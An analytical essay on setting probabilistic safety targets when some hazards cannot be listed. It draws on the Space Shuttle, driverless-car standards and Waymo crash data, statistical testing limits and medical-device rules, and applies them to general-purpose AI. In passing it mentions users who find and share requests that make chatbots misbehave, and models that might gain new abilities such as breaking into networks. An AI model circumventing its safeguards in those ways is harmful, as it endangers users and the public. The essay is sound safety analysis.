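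Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. A simplified calculation can assume that unlisted hazards destroy either 1 flight in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The chance of 24 safe flights is about 8% if the true figure is 1 in 10, and about 98% if it is 1 in 1,000. An analyst who initially considered the two figures equally likely should now give the worse one a probability of 8%, which makes the average risk from unlisted hazards about 1 in 118 per flight. A more optimistic analyst, who initially gave the worse figure a probability of only 1%, ends with an average of about 1 in 925. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly to the same flights, but their answers differ by a factor of about eight.

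Kaplan and Garrick would say that two rational people with the same background knowledge must start from the same probabilities. But nobody knows which starting probabilities that knowledge supports for hazards nobody has imagined. The starting probabilities would matter less after thousands of flights, but a new vehicle has to meet its target before its first flight.

Their evidence is also flawed, because whenever an unlisted hazard causes an accident, analysts name it and add it to the list, so the "other" category never has any accidents recorded against it. The record would look the same whether unlisted hazards had caused ten accidents or none. A better question is how often accidents have come from hazards that were not on the list at the time. Benjamin and colleagues ask a similar question, so their method is the more useful of the two, even though its theoretical basis is weaker.

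Every triplet also needs a figure for the damage, but Kaplan and Garrick explain how to find only the probability of "other", not its damage. This gap does little harm for a spacecraft, because NASA fixes the outcome in advance as the loss of the crew and estimates only its probability. Where unlisted failures might do anything from wasting an afternoon to killing thousands of people, a single probability for all of them would be nearly useless for comparison with a target.

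### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science faced the same difficulty with theories. A scientist who divides 100% of the probability among the known theories of a phenomenon leaves none for a theory that nobody has proposed. Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, argued in his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference* for a "catch-all hypothesis", the claim that none of the known theories is true. If a scientist gives the catch-all some probability, the scientist can later reassign some of it to a new theory.

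In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), Wesley Salmon objected that revising the probability of any hypothesis with Bayes' theorem also requires knowing how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Salmon saw no way to know this for "some theory nobody has thought of" without foreseeing the future of science, because nobody can derive predictions from such a theory. Engineers can predict frequent losses from an unlisted hazard that destroys 1 flight in 10. This made the calculation for the Shuttle possible, but only because the outcome was already defined.

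John Earman raised a different problem in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). If each new theory takes its share from the catch-all, the catch-all keeps shrinking, and later theories have to start with smaller and smaller probabilities. The same thing happens with hazards. Suppose an engineer reserves a probability of 1 in 1,000 for unlisted hazards and then discovers one that will destroy a vehicle once in 50 flights. The reserve is too small to cover it, so the engineer has to raise the total. The engineer should probably raise the reserve as well, since a surprise of that size suggests that the search for hazards was poor. Subtracting every discovery from the reserve assumes that each one brings the list closer to completion, but some discoveries are evidence that the list is less complete than the engineer thought.

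Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed in *New Theory About Old Evidence* (2016) that the catch-all should have a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. This better reflects how little anyone knows, but it may not help much with a safety target. If the set includes high values for r, nobody can show that the target has been met, and excluding those values requires evidence from another source.

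### Probabilities after a discovery

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø argue in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013) that when a person discovers a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones should keep the same ratios to one another. Ordinary Bayesian revision removes possibilities that the evidence has ruled out and scales up the rest. Karni and Vierø reverse this by adding a possibility and scaling down the others in proportion.

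For instance, engineers might think that if the next flight fails, the cause will be the engines with 60% probability, the landing with 30% and the heat shield with 10%. They then discover a weakness in the booster seals and give it a 50% probability. The other three fall to 30%, 15% and 5%, and the engines are still twice as likely a cause as the landing. If the engineers had given the seals 10%, the other figures would be 54%, 27% and 9%, with the same ratios. Both sets of figures satisfy the rule, so it doesn't determine the probability for the seals, which a safety target depends on.

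Even the claim about ratios is disputed. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that discovering a new possibility can also be evidence about the older ones. Engineers who learn that cold stiffens the booster seals have a reason to worry about every other rubber part on the vehicle, but much less reason to worry about software, so keeping the old ratios would be a mistake.

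In a later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø let a person assign both a probability and a value to meeting something currently unimaginable. This comes closest to giving the remainder a severity. But the value is derived from the person's choices, so it measures how much they fear or welcome the unknown. Two regulators with different temperaments could attach very different values to the same unlisted hazards without breaking any rule.

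The theories show that a person can reserve probability for unlisted hazards without contradiction, so such a number is not meaningless. However, they give no way of choosing the number, and NASA chose its own by looking at other rockets.

### Earlier AI models as a guide to the next one

A developer of general-purpose AI systems could copy this approach. Before releasing a model, it would list the serious failures it expects and how many incidents each should cause in the first year. A year later it would count all the serious incidents, including those from failures it hadn't listed. If its past five models had 60 serious incidents in total and the lists had predicted 20, the developer should plan for about three times as many incidents as its next list predicts.

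There is a fair case for trying, because the four launch programmes differed in design, purpose and country, yet their ratios all lay between 1 and 10. The Shuttle, a reusable winged orbiter covered in ceramic tiles, was unlike any spacecraft before it, and its ratio of 5 was not extreme. This is not an independent test, however, because the Shuttle's ratio helped to define the range. Benjamin and colleagues attribute large margins partly to organisational faults, such as haste and poor oversight of suppliers, that have little to do with rockets. An outsider could look for these faults in an AI company before a release.

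The comparison works much less well for abilities that no earlier model had. Every rocket in the historical record had the same job, and the worst thing that could happen on a launch was well understood, so even a new fault usually ended in a kind of loss that was already in the statistics. A new AI model may be able to cause a kind of harm that its predecessors could not. One example would be the first model able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The incident records of earlier models would contain no such break-ins. If the developer hadn't thought of the ability either, its list would have no entry for it, and multiplying by three would still give zero. The developer could apply the ratio to its total for all harms, but then it would be estimating the frequency of break-ins from the frequency of harms such as bad medical advice.

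It is also unclear what would count as a flight for an AI system. NASA's margin falls to zero after at least 125 flights if the risk has levelled off. A popular chatbot passes 125 conversations almost at once, long before anyone has investigated their failures. After the Challenger accident, NASA could stop flying and redesign the boosters, and only one crew had been exposed to the final failure. An AI developer may give millions of people access to a model in the same week and replace it within a year, so faults have less time to show up.

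The ratio would also depend on whether the next model is compared with earlier chatbots, computer programs in general or new employees who have been given a password. NASA had to choose a comparison group too, but among rockets the ratios ranged from about 1 to about 10. Nobody has shown that the range for AI would be nearly as narrow.

The method seems reasonable for harms that earlier models could already cause but very weak for harms that depend on a new ability. Developers could test this by calculating the ratio for models they have already released and checking whether it jumped whenever a model gained an important new skill. The count of incidents would probably be too low, though, because some are harder to notice than a rocket explosion. A person who uses a chatbot to commit fraud, for example, has good reason to hide it.

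## Automated cars and road situations that cannot all be listed

A large fleet of driverless taxis makes 135 journeys in well under an hour, while the Space Shuttle took 30 years to fly that many times. The fleet's operator can therefore count crashes instead of inferring the risk from other vehicles. This makes cars a good test of the main reply to the argument against probabilistic targets, which is that measuring how often bad outcomes occur removes the need for a list of possible failures. Carmakers also need that reply more than most manufacturers do, because no engineer can list everything that happens on a road.

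### Harm with nothing broken

Suppose a car brakes by itself when its camera detects a cyclist ahead. On a fast road, it comes up behind a van with a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors. The car brakes hard and a lorry runs into the back of it. The camera and brakes worked and the program ran as written, so a fault tree that includes only component failures would not include this crash.

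The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults. A second standard, ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm from a system that is working as designed. According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), engineers following ISO 21448 look for hazards from inadequate performance, poor situational awareness, confusing controls and foreseeable misuse.

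ISO 21448 sorts road situations, which it calls scenarios, by whether the engineers know about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously. The examples in this table are invented:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A parked van, which the car passes safely | Low sun that blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | An unfamiliar road sign that the car happens to handle well | The photograph of the cyclist, before anyone has thought of it |

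Engineers redesign the car to deal with known hazards and search for unknown ones so that they can deal with those too. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the standard original because it explicitly addresses situations that are both unknown and unsafe. These situations are the source of r, the unlisted remainder, but counting them would not measure r because, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out, the size of each class in the standard represents the number of scenarios and not the risk from them. Finding and fixing a thousand very rare situations may reduce the risk less than fixing one that occurs every week.

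Searching for unknown hazards does uncover some. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. The tests also exposed a number of unsafe situations that nobody had known about. Such a weak system probably has many hazards that are easy to find, so we can't infer much from this result about how many a search would miss in a good system.

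### Restricting where the car drives

A carmaker can shorten the list of situations by limiting where and when the car drives. An automated system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather, in which its makers designed it to work. (Makers of medical devices set a comparable limit by stating an intended use.) If engineers distinguish ten types of road, six types of weather and three levels of light, they have 180 combinations to consider. If a taxi keeps to two types of street and runs only in dry weather or light rain, they have twelve.

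This restriction removes unforeseen hazards as well as listed ones. A taxi that stays in a city without snow avoids skidding on packed snow, along with any other hazards of snowy roads that its engineers overlooked. In the sum used for the lift, the restriction reduces r as well as the p's. Few of the methods used for aircraft or reactors can reduce both before an accident.

Each of the twelve combinations still contains an endless variety of people, animals and objects. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain that mobile robots in an open work yard may swerve in the wrong way to avoid a moving object if the engineers did not know that the robots would meet objects of that type. Adler and Klaes conclude that engineers can hardly foresee and test all the relevant conditions in open surroundings.

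The car also has to stay inside its domain, even when a storm arrives halfway through a journey. An operator that controls every vehicle can at least change the limits quickly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, suspended its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction sites. *Data*, a report on the news site Tucson.com, notes that federal records showed no Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix, which means Waymo narrowed the domain there without waiting for a crash.

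### What counts as evidence about unknown situations

No amount of searching can prove that no unknown hazards remain. The criterion in ISO 21448 is instead whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown situation that leads to dangerous behaviour is "sufficiently small". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard sets no figure for this but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Engineers evaluate the risk from known situations directly, but for unknown ones they have to rely on statistical testing, which in practice means driving long distances under representative conditions and counting what goes wrong.

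The carmaker therefore has to choose its own limit. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) lists several principles that the standard offers as examples. One is a positive risk balance, which means automated cars should do less harm overall than the human drivers they replace. The carmaker then turns the limit into a validation target, such as a number of miles to drive without a certain kind of crash.

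The standard also requires that no known situation lead to an unreasonable risk for particular road users, even if the car is safe on average. A car that halved road deaths but regularly failed to notice people in wheelchairs would violate this requirement, but only if somebody had discovered the problem.

Some engineers divide the overall limit among types of situation, much as aviation regulators divided theirs among a hundred failure conditions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes separate targets for each class of scenario within the operational design domain. This makes testing more manageable, since a team can simulate thousands of left turns without driving across a city to find them. But it again depends on a list, and a situation nobody has imagined may belong to none of the classes. Only driving on ordinary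 roads samples every kind of situation at its natural frequency. The standard also calls for makers to keep checking after release. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this includes monitoring whether the estimate of residual risk made at release was accurate.

### Measuring the outcome instead of listing the causes

An assessor who can measure R, the total probability of serious harm, does not need to work out the p's or r, just as an insurer that knows how often cars crash can set a fair premium without knowing why they crash. A crash caused by a photograph on a van counts the same as one caused by a burst tyre. If this works, the first premise of the argument against probabilistic targets is false, since a target could apply to a system whose failure conditions nobody has named. Someone would still have to list the outcomes that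 count as harm, such as "a person dies", but that list can be very short.

The amount of evidence needed follows from a short calculation. Let λ be the true rate of failure per hour, and suppose that it stays constant and that one failure does not make another more likely. The probability of running for n hours without a failure is then

e^(−λn)

The assessor wants to rule out a rate as high as the target. The record has to be long enough that, if the rate really were that high, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

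e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

This is where the "three divided by that number" rule used earlier for lifts comes from. The table gives the length of the test for three targets:

| Target | Hours without a failure | If one system runs day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 failure in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 failure in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

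A thousand copies running together would still need about 340 years of testing to show that they meet the aviation limit of one in a billion. A single failure during the test would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the test would have to run more than 50% longer.

### Why testing cannot establish one in a billion

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), apply this reasoning to programs on which lives depend. They conclude that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of such software, and they reject two ways of avoiding the long test. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix mistakes. They find that these models still require excessive testing.

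The other method is to have separate teams write several versions of the same program, so that the rest can outvote a mistake in one. As with an airliner's backup displays, this works only if the versions fail independently, and different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult part of a task. In a companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. An experiment would have to run long enough to observe joint failures, which would require the long test that the method was supposed to avoid.

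Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). The immediate reason for the paper was the one-in-a-billion requirement for some safety-critical systems, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They examined how much reliability an assessor can justify from testing, growth models, calculations from a system's structure and the argument that good engineers had followed good practice. Combining these kinds of evidence justifies a higher level of reliability, but not one high enough to meet the requirement for complex software.

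A test without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than people tend to expect. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and a program then runs for 10,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 10,000 hours without failing is only about one half. An assessor may have good reasons to start with more confidence, but they must come from outside the test.

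Programs that learn from examples look even further from the target. Adler and Klaes compare them with the strictest level in a general safety standard, which allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed. Programs that classify images or other data usually get between one in ten and one in 1,000 wrong. The comparison is a little too pessimistic for cars, which have many chances to detect a pedestrian, in successive images and often through several kinds of sensor. However, these chances are not independent, because a coat that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next.

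Kaindl and Kramer (2020) are more hopeful in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*. They propose using generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a learned program will do on new examples than on those it was trained on. The bounds they discuss were still wrong by orders of magnitude, and they hold only if the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Kaindl and Kramer therefore want such programs to give no answer outside the range of their training, which is a kind of operational design domain for a single component.

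### The record of a driverless fleet

Human drivers provide a much easier target than airliners do. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the US rate of fatal crashes has stayed at around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. These figures suggested that no company could prove its cars safe by driving them before it sold them.

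Ten years later, one company has nearly reached the smaller figure with paying passengers on board. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles on similar streets in the same areas, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts and treat the human rate as exactly known:

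| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

This is strong evidence, and nobody had to list the causes of crashes to obtain it. Even the least favorable end of the last interval is a large improvement. The company collected the data itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes enough for others to repeat the calculation.

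An independent study supports the general finding but shows a smaller effect. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found 68% fewer than with human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, the rate was 4% higher. The institute could not make the same comparison for other companies because they have to report their crashes but not their mileage.

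The choice of comparison also matters. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and low-speed crashes do less damage.

It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate result on deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. If that were the only fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate would, by a rough calculation, be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the national figure for human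 drivers. The crash belongs in this comparison even if Waymo was not to blame, because the human figures also include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

Applying the 95% reduction to deaths would be a guess. Even among crashes of similar severity, the reductions range from 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at junctions to 48% for rear-end ones. The record also contains no freeway driving and almost no snow. It provides little evidence about faults that affect many cars together, such as a bad software update sent to the whole fleet overnight. Such a fault might occur once in ten years and injure hundreds of people, and the mileage calculation would be misleading because the crashes would not be independent.

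### Estimating how often something new will happen

A fleet's records can also help to measure how much its engineers have yet to see. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next event will be of a type not seen before:

(number of types seen exactly once) / (total number of events)

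This works because an event that is the only example of its type would look new if it were removed from the record and compared with the rest. The proportion of such events in the record is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next event will be new.

Suppose a fleet records 2,000 near misses and its engineers sort them into 150 types, 40 of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next near miss will be of a new type is about 40 in 2,000, or 2%. If the cars have one near miss every 5,000 miles, they will meet a new type about every 250,000 miles. If the fleet drives four million miles a week, it would find about sixteen new types in the next week, though the number should fall as the record grows.

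This formula is useful for deciding whether to keep looking. It is a simpler relative of the test that Li and colleagues applied to AI coding agents, and it has the same weakness, because the result depends on how finely somebody has divided the types. It also estimates how often something new will happen but not how bad it will be. A cardboard box blowing across the road and a petrol tanker lying on its side would count equally as new types of near miss.

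The engineers could apply the formula to serious crashes alone, but Waymo has had only about three. If all three were of different types, the formula would give three divided by three, a 100% chance that the next one will be of a new type. This estimate is unreliable because three crashes provide almost no information about how varied future serious crashes will be.

### What has to stay the same

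A measured rate applies to the future only if the system stays the same. Kaindl and Kramer cite guidance in a general safety standard that allows engineers to estimate software reliability from past use, but only if the software has not changed at all. Waymo's figures don't meet this condition because they pool miles from successive versions of its software and hardware. They describe the average of those versions, and a new version could be worse. Waymo therefore decides whether each version is safe enough in a separate assessment before release, which still relies on judgement about hazards, and uses the crash record as a later check on that process.

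The surroundings have to stay similar as well. Roads change slowly, and a company that moves into a new city can start with a few cars. The failures also have to be small enough for others to survive and learn from. A car crash is terrible for the people in it, but the city and the company carry on, and the engineers can study what happened. Nobody could estimate the rate of an event that destroys the city by waiting for a few examples.

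A general-purpose AI system could meet the first condition, because its developer can leave a trained model unchanged for months and a popular model gathers experience much faster than a car does. A chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day reaches three billion in a month, which is the number needed to show a failure rate below one in a billion per request. Testing that Butler and Finelli found would take too long would then take 30 days. However, developers also change the instructions, safety filters and tools around a model, and any of these changes can alter what it does. For example, an unchanged model that gains the ability to send email is a different system for this purpose.

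Checking the three billion answers is the greater difficulty, because the harm from a chatbot's answer is often much harder to notice than a car crash. If the developer notices only one in every 100 harmful answers, it needs 100 times as many requests to support the same limit, and it has to know that proportion. Automatic checks can cover every answer, but they detect only the kinds of harm that somebody has specified, so they again depend on a list.

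An AI system's environment is also less stable than a road. Some users search for requests that make a chatbot misbehave and publish the ones that work. A failure that occurred once in a billion requests last month may occur thousands of times today because people are copying the request that causes it, even though the model has not changed. The formula assumes that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, and neither would be true here. Pranksters also interfere with driverless taxis, but they are a small part of the traffic.

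For common and fairly mild harms that somebody notices, such as wrong answers to customers' questions about refunds, an AI developer can meet all three conditions well enough. It can release a new version to a few users, count the complaints and compare the rate with a target, without listing the ways the system might go wrong. The method fails for harms so severe that even the first few would be unacceptable.

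Researchers can at least look for a relationship between minor and fatal car crashes, because both result from vehicles hitting things, and the damage depends largely on speed and mass. Nobody has established a similar relationship between an AI system's everyday mistakes and a catastrophe. A model that gives fewer wrong answers about refunds may be no less likely to help someone make a weapon, and it may be more likely to if it improved because it became more capable in general.

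## Medical devices and the limit set by an intended use

The maker of a medical device states what the device is for, who may operate it and on which patients. This shortens the list of hazards, much as an operational design domain does for a car. A general-purpose AI system comes with no such statement, but companies now build medical devices on these systems. Comparing those devices with older ones helps to show whether an AI system's failures are hard to list because of machine learning or because of its range of uses.

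### From intended use to acceptable risk

The international standard for managing the risks of medical devices is ISO 14971. Its current edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), sets out the work in roughly this order:

1. State the intended use, including the illness, the patients, the users and the setting.
2. Write down reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the maker did not intend but that "readily predictable human behaviour" can lead to.
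3. List the known and foreseeable hazards, and the hazardous situations in which they could reach somebody.
4. Estimate the probability and the severity of the harm from each hazardous situation.
5. Decide whether each risk is acceptable, and reduce those that are not.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as electricity. A hazardous situation is close to what aviation engineers call a failure condition, except that it can arise when nothing has failed. For example, a defibrillator gives patients electric shocks in normal operation.

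A manufacturer cannot get rid of foreseeable misuse by printing a warning. ISO's guidance on the standard, ISO/TR 24971 (adopted unchanged by India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices*, 2023), gives the example of a single-use device. User tests showed that people understood the warning against reuse, but that some would probably ignore it. The manufacturer therefore has to assess the risk from reuse as well, and may have to change the design. A syringe that destroys itself after one injection, for example, would prevent reuse.

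Unlike the FAA, ISO sets no maximum probability for any class of harm. It considers medical devices too varied for a universal limit to be meaningful, so each manufacturer chooses its own criteria, including any probabilistic target. The guidance advises choosing them before the assessment starts, so that the results can't influence the choice. A risk that doesn't meet the criteria may still be acceptable if the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it and has evidence that the benefits of the intended use outweigh it. Otherwise, the manufacturer can change the device or narrow its intended use.

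### An infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose a company intends its pump to give morphine to adults on hospital wards, with trained nurses operating it. Foreseeable misuse might include a nurse using the pump for a child, or a visitor pressing the button for a sleeping patient. One hazardous situation is the patient receiving morphine much too fast.

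The guidance suggests splitting the probability of harm, P, into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm:

P = P1 × P2

Suppose, with invented figures, that the valve that stops the drug from flowing freely fails in one treatment in 10,000, and that in a tenth of those treatments a nurse has also left a clamp open. P1 is then one in 100,000. P2 depends on the harm:

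| Harm | P2 | P, per treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness that passes by itself | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Breathing trouble that needs treatment | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |

On a sample scale in the guidance, anything below one in a million counts as "improbable", so the company would enter this death as an improbable but fatal risk and check it against its criteria. The guidance lets manufacturers state probabilities per use, per device, per hour or for a whole population, and the choice affects how likely the death seems. If hospitals gave ten million treatments a year with this pump, the "improbable" death would happen about once a year.

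Splitting the probability also separates engineering knowledge from medical knowledge. An engineer can find P1 by testing valves, while P2 and the severity come from doctors who know what too much morphine does to an adult.

### Judging a risk by its severity alone

Suppose a mistake in the pump's software makes it misread the dose whenever someone presses the keys in a particular, unusual order. This is a development error, and it stays hidden otherwise. According to the guidance, experts have not agreed on any method for estimating the probability of such faults. The guidance puts sabotage in the same group, along with new hazards that scientists don't yet understand, such as the infectious agent behind mad cow disease.

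If a company knows P2 but not P1, it can assume the worst and set P1 to one. For the pump, the probability of death would then be one in 100 per treatment, as though every patient received an overdose. The company would know that it had to reduce the risk, but not by how much. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, quotes IEC 62304, a separate standard for medical software, under which makers must assume that the probability of a software failure is one. The consultancy complains that nobody can reasonably work with that figure alone, because most of the resulting risks would look unacceptable.

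Under the guidance, a company that cannot estimate the probability of harm at all should evaluate the risk on severity alone. It should first try to prevent the hazardous situation or stop it from causing harm, and if neither is possible, make the harm less severe. Like the FAA, ISO expects more careful development work where a mistake would do more damage.

The guidance gives the example of a ventilator whose software could fail and force air into a patient's lungs at too high a pressure. The best remedy is a blower too weak to produce a dangerous pressure. The next best is a valve that releases the excess, and the weakest is an instruction to use only the manufacturer's hose. With the weak blower, the software's failure rate doesn't matter for this harm. The pump's maker could similarly fit a reservoir too small to hold a fatal dose. That would prevent fatal overdoses even from unlisted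 causes, much as a containment building works whatever melted the fuel, but it would not help a patient whose pump silently stopped.

This procedure lists hazardous situations without estimating a probability of failure, and the FAA treats software mistakes the same way, so the lack of a credible probability does not by itself set AI apart. But someone must still identify the hazardous situation and know how bad it could be. The pump's maker can do both because it knows the drug, the patients and the ward.

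The standard covers hazards that are "known and foreseeable", so a manufacturer can comply without any bound on r, the unlisted remainder. The manufacturer must instead keep collecting information after release and check it for hazards that nobody had recognised. The guidance recommends closer monitoring for new kinds of treatment and technology. This is reasonable for a pump, since most of its unlisted faults would harm one patient at a time and a hospital would probably notice them.

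### What the FDA has said about generative AI

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. The intended use also helps determine how strictly the agency regulates it. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA discussion paper and not official guidance, explains why the intended use is harder to define for generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content.

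One of its examples is a program that summarises a conversation between a doctor and a patient. The program may invent a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned. Another is an app that tells people whether a herb is known to interact with a drug. The FDA generally treats an ordinary version of this app as low risk and does not enforce its device rules against it. A generative version might go on to recommend a different herb and drug, which is a medical function that its maker never intended.

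The FDA also considered it "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", especially because a slight change in wording can produce a different answer. Many device makers build on a large model from another company. They may know little about its training and have no control over later changes to it, but they remain responsible for the device.

The agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed these problems in November 2024. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) describes the outputs of such devices as "potentially unbounded". The committee still wanted manufacturers to submit the known or potential ways a device could fail, together with its error rates, the severity of its errors and how often it makes things up. For the period after release, the committee discussed automated monitoring, a limited first deployment,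 and tracking how often health professionals correct the device. Tracking corrections could work well where a professional checks every output, because each correction records a near miss, but it produces no record when a patient uses a chatbot alone.

The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for diagnosing or treating psychiatric conditions. According to ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025), members stressed how hard it is to monitor risks such as suicidal thoughts. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that members did not know how to respond to some of the agency's questions.

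In August 2026 the agency asked for public comments on a longer discussion paper. The paper proposes assessing a device's competence through benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings, an approach loosely modelled on how doctors are trained and evaluated (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* explains that the tests might cover whether the device recognises an emergency and stays within its stated purpose. Regulators would grade the risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. The FAA similarly grades autopilots by their authority. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards.

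Nobody licenses doctors by listing every mistake they could make, so the comparison is a fair reply to the claim that safety always requires a complete list. But examiners can test a doctor on a few hundred questions because they have long experience of what people who pass can do. There is much less reason to assume that a model that answers hard questions correctly will also get easy ones right.

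None of this is settled policy. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that the FDA had received hundreds of comments. Formal guidance is likely to follow, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency has given "Breakthrough" status to at least two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. This status is meant to help with development and review, but it does not allow the device to be sold.

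### One model with two uses

The FDA points out that a program that identifies tumour tissue in an image could use the same underlying model as a chatbot that discusses the image with a patient. If the program is much easier to assess than the chatbot, machine learning can't fully explain the difference.

The first program's two basic mistakes are missing a tumour and reporting one that isn't there, and doctors know what each can lead to. Suppose, with invented figures, that one image in 50 contains a tumour and the program misses one tumour in 20. P1, the probability that it misses a tumour in a given image, is then one in 1,000. If one miss in ten delays treatment long enough to cause serious harm, P2 is one in ten and P is one in 10,000 per image.

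The maker can measure the miss rate by running the program on images that specialists have labelled. About 300 images of tumours would normally be enough to distinguish a miss rate of one in 20 from one in ten. The learned program therefore fits the formula better than the pump's hand-written software, whose hidden mistake has no measurable rate. This is partly because the learned program makes mistakes often enough to count. The measurement applies only to patients and microscopes similar to those in the test, so the maker has to state these in the intended use and check that hospitals keep to them.

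The tools that draft X-ray reports fall in between. They write free text, so nobody could list every wrong sentence, but most errors belong to a few groups, such as leaving out a finding, inventing one or putting it on the wrong side of the body. A radiologist can say how serious each kind of error would be for a given finding. Grading the errors as mild because a radiologist will check the draft would assume that the radiologist catches them, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a malfunction. The maker would need to test that assumption with tired radiologists at the end of a shift.

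### A narrow label on an open conversation

A narrow intended use does not always keep the list of hazards short. Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a large language model and sells it only to answer questions about one blood-pressure drug. Patients will also ask it about chest pain, their children's fevers and their tax returns, and some will tell it that they want to die. This is foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971, so the company has to consider the resulting hazards, which can arise from almost anything a person might say to a chatbot.

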